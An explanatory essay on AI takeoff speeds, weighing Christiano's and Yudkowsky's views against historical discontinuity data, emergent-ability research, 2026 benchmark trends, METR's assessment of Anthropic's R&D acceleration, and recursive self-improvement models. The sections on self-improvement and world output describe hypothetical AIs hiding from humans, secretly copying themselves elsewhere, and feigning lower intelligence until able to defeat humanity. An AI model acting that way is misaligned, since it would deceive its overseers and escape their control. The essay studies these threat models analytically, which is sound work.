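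If AI behaves like this, developers might enlarge their models many times and see modest improvements, then enlarge them once more and see an overwhelming one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, as GPT-2. Another hundredfold increase might bring another incremental improvement, or it might bring a sudden jump.

Humans took about seven million years to evolve from ape-like ancestors, a small fraction of the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving. AI research began in the 1950s, and the same fraction of its history is about one year. Astral Codex Ten reasonably calls this comparison very forced, but notes that a single year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

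Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science, technology or accumulating culture, because these had little to do with how they survived and reproduced. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things could therefore go unmade for millions of years. Once such changes began to help our ancestors reproduce, their abilities improved rapidly. In his view, progress is continuous on whatever evolution selects for but can be sudden on everything else. He argues that AI developers do select for usefulness, so they won't leave an easy, enormous improvement unmade.

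An Astral Codex Ten essay compares chimpanzees to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople on the first day, and AI companies care about profit, so the essay concludes that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

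Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant. He argued that since few genes separate us from chimpanzees, there must be a small change that adds many abilities at once. He granted that the path should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability. But he thought Christiano had only given a reason why AI might differ from evolution, and had then assumed a smooth curve without deriving it.

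Both men have a point. The human case shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but we can't infer from it how often that happens when thousands of well-paid people are looking for such changes. Christiano's answer also works better for some abilities than for others, because developers improve what they can measure or sell. An ability that no test covers and no customer has asked for could lie unused in AI systems, as science did in chimpanzees.

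Christiano accepts that his answer is a bit weaker when comparing people with one another, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did with chimpanzees. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had a brain of about the usual size but was vastly better at science than most people.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky's other candidate for a threshold is the point at which AI can improve itself. He once imagined minds that think a million times faster than ours and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. The number of transistors on a computer chip used to double about every year and a half, but that was with human engineers working at human speed. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect the faster minds to need as long for the next generation of hardware.

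Christiano replied that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. He accepts that AI will speed up AI research and that this will lead to runaway growth, but he denies that the growth will begin with a jump.

Suppose every improvement that an AI finds lets it find, on average, *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and the process stops. If *k* is 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Above 1 the process doesn't stop by itself, so Yudkowsky is right that 1 is a threshold. But if *k* rises gradually over several years, as Christiano expects, researchers will see the total gain from each improvement grow from two to ten to a hundred before *k* passes 1. If a single new model raises *k* from 0.5 to 1.1, they won't get that warning.

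Yudkowsky also described how a precursor could exist without changing the world. In his story, a laboratory uses an AI for minor research jobs inside the company. The staff then have its successor work on its own design, get an exciting result and give it ten times the computing power. The next system is general enough to notice that there are humans it should hide from, and it secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. He insisted that this was only one of many possibilities. He needed just one case in which a system had most of the final design but almost none of the final effect, such as a system that never left the building.

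AI Impacts' list of arguments for a discontinuity includes one that does not depend on AI improving itself. Once a company has developed an AI that can do a skilled job, making copies takes little extra effort, so the supply of such workers could go from zero to millions very quickly. A believer in gradual progress would answer that the first such AI will probably be expensive to run, and that companies will already have made millions of copies of the slightly worse AI before it.

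### World output as a yardstick

Christiano's test depends on AI progress showing up in world economic output, and Yudkowsky doubts that it will. He expected output to keep growing by about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

One reason is regulation, which can delay the use of what AI helps design. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI can already speed up vaccine design, but that design is no longer what delays vaccines, so designing one in an hour instead of a day hardly helps anyone. Astral Codex Ten reports that he was serious when he said AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

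Deception is another reason. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its IQ every six months and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. It would have good reason to spend the next year appearing harmless and less intelligent than it is. Yudkowsky made a similar point that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing will do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught, but one able to hide everything may act. The ability to hide could therefore improve steadily from one model to the next while behaviour changed suddenly.

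Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the team behind *AI 2027*, objects to using world output as a measure at all. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, after which they can no longer prevent a catastrophe. He doubts that this point has much to do with when output speeds up. In the novel *Colossus*, for example, humanity passes its point of no return when the President hands over the missiles, which is unrelated to the economy.

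Kokotajlo also argues that if takeoff is gradual, years of visible economic upheaval must come before powerful AI. If that upheaval hasn't started, someone with independent reasons to expect powerful AI soon should think a gradual takeoff less likely, while someone confident that takeoff will be gradual should conclude that powerful AI is still a long way off. Kokotajlo suspected that Christiano reasoned in the second way, though he wasn't sure how much weight Christiano gave it.

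World output has advantages as a measure because statisticians already track it and no forecaster can redefine it afterwards to make a trend look smooth. But Christiano's test combines the prediction that AI will improve without jumps with the prediction that people will put each improvement to use. If the one-year doubling comes first, the test won't show which prediction was wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that this second prediction explains much of today's disagreement about risk. She writes that many people who aren't very worried about risk now expect AGI within a few years, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. If AI takes over all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, the measure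 is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they make in each calendar year. AI Impacts uses the same unit for jumps.

### What history shows about jumps

Christiano often compares AI with chess programs, ships and the world economy, which mostly improved steadily. Yudkowsky prefers examples of sudden jumps, such as nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers. Either of them can keep finding examples indefinitely, which Astral Codex Ten's readers know as "reference class tennis". AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to improve on this by counting cases of discontinuous progress.

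The researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they chose measures with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. In each trend they looked for jumps of more than ten years' progress and noted which ones clearly departed from the earlier trend.

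| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88, in 20 of the 38 trends | 39, in 15 trends |
| Clear departures from the earlier trend | 20, in 16 trends | 14, in 12 trends |

One event can produce jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps came from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a clear jump, equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, in at least one measure. The other 53 produced jumps that were smaller or less certain.

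Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, a message could cross the ocean only as fast as a ship, and ships got faster slowly. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots, and the steamship *Oregon* managed 18.6 knots in 1884, an improvement of about a thirtieth of a knot per year. AI Impacts calculated that the cable brought 2,085 years of progress at once in the speed of a short message, and that a second cable in 1866 added another 1,335 years. But it found no jump of even ten years when it measured telecommunications performance by bandwidth multiplied by distance, which also accounts for how much information gets through.

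Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. They are the closest example in the study to Yudkowsky's threshold, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. But they don't seem to have clearly improved explosive energy per dollar, although the evidence on that is weak. Christiano would expect progress to be smoothest on whatever buyers care about most, which is usually cost. Yudkowsky could reply that the bomb's cost made no difference to the people in Hiroshima.

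The study also supplies a fairer version of the Wright brothers example. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The speed at which a weapon could be delivered across that ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since the Wrights first flew in 1903, so an admiral who followed them would have had sixteen years of warning, while one who watched only ships would have had none. In this case Christiano is right that worse versions came first, and Yudkowsky is right that they had almost no effect on the measure that later jumped.

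Several famous breakthroughs turned out not to be jumps of this size. Penicillin didn't bring US syphilis deaths down ten years ahead of trend, and particle accelerators improved without any such jump. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom, wasn't more than ten years ahead of trend either, though the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

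Sometimes the pace of progress changed. After a new class of superconductors appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A forecaster who looks only for jumps can miss these changes, because the first year on a steeper path may be only slightly above the old trend. The effects of AI improving AI would probably first appear as a change of pace like these.

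### How far the study can support a base rate

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a clear jump of more than a century of progress. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so a randomly chosen trend would probably do so less often, and the chance of such a jump in AI can't be assumed to be one in three. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound. But it examined some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

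The figure also depends on how long a period each trend covers, which for tall structures is more than four thousand years. The study gives two very different rates that a forecaster could use. The average trend had 0.001 clear, century-sized jumps per year, which would give AI a 1% chance of such a jump over a decade. But 1.4% of all new data points were jumps of this kind, so if some measure of AI sets three records a year, its thirty new data points in a decade would give a chance of about 35%. The second estimate is so much higher because AI sets records far more often than cathedrals did.

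AI Impacts also measured jumps in years of earlier progress, which is a problem that better sampling wouldn't solve, because AI improves enormously in a year. On a measure that doubles every four months, ten years of progress, the study's threshold, is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. No new model is likely to improve on the last one by that much. The study would not have counted a jump of two years, a factor of 64, though that could easily be enough to overwhelm a society.

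The study is most useful against very strong opinions. It found ten large exceptions to the claim that technology always advances smoothly, while penicillin shows that an important technology doesn't necessarily cause a jump. The study provides almost no evidence about whether AI will make a jump of one or two years at the critical moment, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about how AI works.

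### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, said in the first of three public lectures that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, as people are now, and that nobody could stop them. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes a period of six to 18 months from the second lecture.

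In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk of a takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He had told his lecture audience that such numbers were subjective opinions, not based on a quantitative model or a reference class.

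Christiano has clearly changed his mind about dates. In an interview that Zvi (2026) quotes, he said he was happy with much of what he had written, but that the most obvious way he had been wrong was that AI had moved far faster than he anticipated. His view had recently shifted further because of how well AI now did at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because the evaluation group METR and Anthropic had reported that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled.

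Early signs suggest that Christiano has not changed his mind about continuity, and the error he admits to is about speed. He fears that AI will do more and more of the work of AI development, making that work faster and better, but his 2018 argument already included this feedback. Zvi, who has followed the debate for years, thought that Christiano could have described almost the same world in 2016, "except for the timing". When Christiano said there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth", he was talking, in context, about whether people would manage it without having to slow down, not about the shape of a curve.

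Christiano also thinks that ten years of AI progress could happen in one. That could still be gradual in the sense used here. If developers released ten models that year and each brought one year of progress at the old rate, each release would move progress about eleven months further ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted any of those releases as a sudden jump.

Christiano's new dates create a problem for his old test. Suppose superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028. For takeoff to be slow by his definition, output would have to have doubled over some earlier four-year period, and it has been growing by only about 3% a year. By that test, the takeoff would be fast, however smoothly the AI systems had improved. The new dates don't contradict his earlier forecast, because he always gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and because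 output might lag behind AI for years. But the problem is close to what Kokotajlo argued. As the expected date moves nearer and the economy stays on trend, less time remains for the intermediate phase that Christiano predicted.

The example in Christiano's second lecture also fits Yudkowsky's view better than one might expect. According to BetaKit, Christiano said that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade. He called this an alarming warning shot for many people and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He said machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for its experiments, but also gets far more money and attention. There is no agreed way to measure mathematical progress, so "a decade" is only his estimate. If it is roughly right, mathematics jumped ahead by about ten years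 in one month. The AI systems behind the jump may have improved no faster than usual and just become good enough to do research. In that case, the jump would appear on a graph of theorems but not on a graph of AI ability. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that this could happen.

The pace also surprised Kokotajlo. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to progress speeding up as much as it did. Later that month, Kokotajlo discussed the future with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change. Patel (2026) had expected a debate, but reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on a good deal. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, yet he gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%, and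 neither regarded the difference as huge.

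## Has AI progress so far been steady or has it jumped?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argue mostly about the future, but researchers have measured language models closely enough to ask whether AI progress has already jumped. It has jumped on some measures but not others, sometimes for the same models in the same months. People at AI companies also see a different record of progress from everyone else, because they get the new models first.

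### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about jumps in language models began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had about 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose steeply.

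A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an answer counts only when every step is right. If a model improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step, its score rises only from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like almost no progress. At 80% per step it solves about 11% of the problems (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

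Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit when only some digits were wrong, and the sudden rise in scores became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Wei and colleagues had already warned that such scoring could disguise gradual improvement, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest.

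Later work supported both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even when the tests were marked on a smoother scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model assigns to each particular wrong answer, as well as to the right one. A model can therefore improve smoothly at predicting text without anyone being able to forecast when its score on a given test will rise sharply.

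All-or-nothing marking can be reasonable. A payroll program that gets nine steps out of ten right still pays people the wrong amount, so the buyer cares about the jump from 11% to 60% in whole-task success, not the smooth improvement in individual steps. Yudkowsky made much the same point about trends that people find only afterwards, once they know what to plot.

### Two measures of the same six months

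The same disagreement between measures reappeared in 2026 on a much harder test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

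That last figure comes from the Standard harness, the software through which ARC Prize connects every model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point gap between those results does not reflect progress over time, so comparing March's 0.5% with September's 99.9% exaggerates the change.

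Over the same months, the research group Epoch AI's capability index rose at close to its usual rate. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index gained roughly the seven or eight points expected at those rates in the six months when the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost nothing to well over half.

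Part of the explanation is that a score on one test can't rise steadily from 0 to 100%. If a model's chance of solving a puzzle depends on the gap between its ability and the puzzle's difficulty, then as its ability improves steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply, and flattens near the top. One way to correct for this is to treat each score as a chance of success and convert it to odds. A score of 0.5% becomes odds of 1 to 199, Opus 5's score becomes about 1 to 2.3, and Astra's becomes 1.7 to 1. The odds improved about 86-fold in the four months to July and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods.

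Three scores can't establish a trend, and tripling every month is very fast. But the odds show no sudden break in the summer of 2026, although a chart of the raw percentages might suggest one. AI Impacts' method can't be used to decide whether this was a jump, because the test was new and had no past trend to depart from. Scores on new tests also tend to start near zero, since the designers look for tasks current models fail. Once a test is public, developers can work on that kind of task, which raises the score on that test far more than an average over many tests.

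An index has the opposite weakness, because averaging hides jumps. If a model suddenly became excellent at breaking into computers but improved at its usual rate elsewhere, its overall score might barely change, even though a bank's security staff would notice at once. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, called the latest models "a step-change in capability".

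Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and checked which best predicted held-back results. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a separate analysis, it found that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

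### Time horizons

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern up to early 2026. At a 50% success rate, GPT-4 could do tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes, GPT-5 could do 214-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours. METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR had suspected a faster pace since 2024, but had evidence from only six models. Its January 2026 update confirmed the faster pace, with a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year.

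The horizon more than tripled in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. That is a doubling every three and a half months, slightly slower than METR's recent trend, so Opus 4.6 was not a sudden jump. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which equals about one month of progress at that pace.

METR could say only that the next model, an early version of Anthropic's larger Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR has too few tasks longer than that, and The Decoder quotes it as calling measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful". If a test contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would change the score on them by 20 percentage points. METR thought its tasks could still show that a new model was much more capable than the existing ones, but not by how much. A real jump might therefore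 be hard to distinguish from an ordinary improvement on the chart. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Some researchers doubt that the growth was exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons. An S-curve starts out looking like an exponential, then bends and levels off. They concluded that the steepest part was already over, and proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning each improve at their own rate. Later measurements count against such an early bend. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours in METR's January table, Opus 4.6 reached about twelve, and Mythos Preview passed sixteen. Their doubt about exponential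 growth still stands, though, because it is very hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. If each new method brings its own S-curve, progress could also slow down and speed up several times.

Ramez Naam's objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to mark them. He finds much shorter horizons in data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

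This is useful evidence, since real work is what most people care about. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI, and they probably give it harder ones as the models improve. If so, the success rate on real work would rise more slowly than the models' ability. The clearest signs of acceleration also come from Anthropic, which had published less of this kind of data, so Naam had little of it to use.

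### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

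Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with exact criteria for success, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

This judgement is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

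The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors'.

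METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. METR calls this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

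In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. For example, a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run.

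METR also listed reasons its overall estimate could be wrong. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has at times understated how much a model could do in practice.

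Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Fast progress might please investors and alarm regulators, so it's hard to guess which way the missing evidence would change a reader's view. METR kept control of its conclusions, so they are worth more than a company's account of itself, but they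 are still one team's judgement of documents that almost nobody else has seen.

### A step at Mythos or a steeper slope

A doubling over one year could come from steady acceleration, or from one big jump with ordinary progress before and after it. The obvious candidate for the jump is Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in about two months. By Anthropic's own figures, its best models had been gaining 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

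Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only one point above the old line. If faster research had produced Mythos Preview, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. The simplest explanation was that Mythos Preview was a much bigger model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observed that it cost about five times as much to use, so it was perhaps five times as large. Such an increase in size brings forward abilities that would have arrived later, and a company can't repeat it every few months. Todd thought a bigger model was a more plausible explanation than AI making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, though he couldn't rule either out.

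A single model's score isn't enough to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. If the pace doubled to 27.2 points a year, the best model would also be 5.8 points above the old trend line after about five months. Only later results can separate the two explanations, because after a one-time jump the best models would stay about 5.8 points above the line, while at double the pace they would be 13.6 points above it after a year and the gap would keep growing.

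METR's data included three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi wrote that he thinks these models rule out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though someone who looked only at public models could make a case for it. The new models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Claude Haiku 5.5.

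The data are still consistent with both a jump and faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October, but only recently, and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. dprkay also acknowledges that the error bars are large enough that a single straight line might fit the true scores.

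The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts the steeper slope but questions its cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning later than OpenAI did. In that case each company has sped up once, and the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice.

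This explanation also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but much of the evidence for that view is redacted. In 2027, a delayed benefit from reasoning models would leave Anthropic on a new straight line, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the line steeper still. For 2026, the best reading seems to be a moderate step at Mythos plus a steeper slope. A pure step looks unlikely now that the internal scores are known.

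### Release day

The public sees progress only when companies release models, which can make steady work look like a series of leaps. Suppose the best model inside a laboratory gains one point a month on some index, and the company releases a model every six months. Its staff try a slightly better version every few weeks, while its customers see no change for six months and then a six-point gain all at once. By AI Impacts' method this gain is not a discontinuity, because it took as long as the earlier rate of progress would predict, but it will seem sudden to customers who compare the new model only with the one they used the day before.

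A delay before release also hides more progress when progress is faster. At Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year, a model that staff had used for three months before release would have been 3.4 points ahead of any public model. At twice that rate, the lead would be 6.8 points, which is more than the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. METR dated the unreleased models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them. On its chart, two of these models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. dprkay calculates that this is about three weeks of progress at the current pace, and suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying models. That would be a small lead, but a company can also get more out of the same model by spending more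 on running it. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as ordinary users do.

Official statements can also lag behind progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

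That document also covered the risks from models that Anthropic had by 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger of a catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the 15 July cutoff. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its old pace, it had by then made more progress than it would once have made in seven months.

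## Could AI that does AI research make steady progress sudden?

METR guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and such an acceleration could lead to more acceleration through recursive self-improvement. Better software, such as algorithms that need less computing power, lets the company run more capable AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips. Those AI researchers then look for the next improvement. Progress keeps accelerating if they find each improvement sooner than the last, which depends on how much harder each one is to find.

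*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI could give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million extra researchers. Leading AI companies now employ a few thousand each. The 22 researchers who wrote the paper include the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, each day. A model uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. If that half-million figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the equivalent workforce could be as small as 2 million or as large as 200 million. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

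### A model with two numbers

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software. When *S* doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. For simplicity, assume that AI does all the research and that the company never buys more chips.

The number *a* is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort makes software improve 2ᵃ times as fast, which is twice as fast if *a* is 1 and less than that if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time *S* doubles, the same effort produces a growth rate that is lower by a factor of 2ᵇ. Since effort grows in step with *S*, the two effects combine:

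growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The constant *c* sets the starting pace. Progress speeds up if *a* is larger than *b*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if *b* is larger. In the table, *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Return to effort (*a*) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
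|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 182 months |

All three curves are smooth, which illustrates AI Impacts' point that an intelligence explosion need not be a discontinuity. When *a* is 1.2, each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the one before. The first takes six months and the tenth takes less than two, a change most people would call sudden.

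If nothing interrupted it, this curve would reach infinitely many doublings after 46 months, so the formula must stop being true before then. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and only this second kind of explosion could happen to real software. METR describes similar confusion about "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback from AI to AI research and others use only for strong feedback.

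### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson released his compute-centred model, which predicts a three-year takeoff, in January 2023. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the two works that founded the economics of recursive self-improvement. The model includes a feedback loop through investment as well as one through research. Impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for more chips, which are used to train better AI. Davidson guessed that investors would start spending heavily around 2034. His guess was years too late, since AI companies already deploy more capital, relative to the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues.

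One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why the research loop could be so powerful once AGI arrives. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposed that ideas would be a hundred times harder to find by the time of AGI, so a doubling would take 4 million researcher-years. But he also supposed that a company could run 100 million copies of the AGI on a tenth of the computing power that trained it, and those copies would finish a doubling in weeks.

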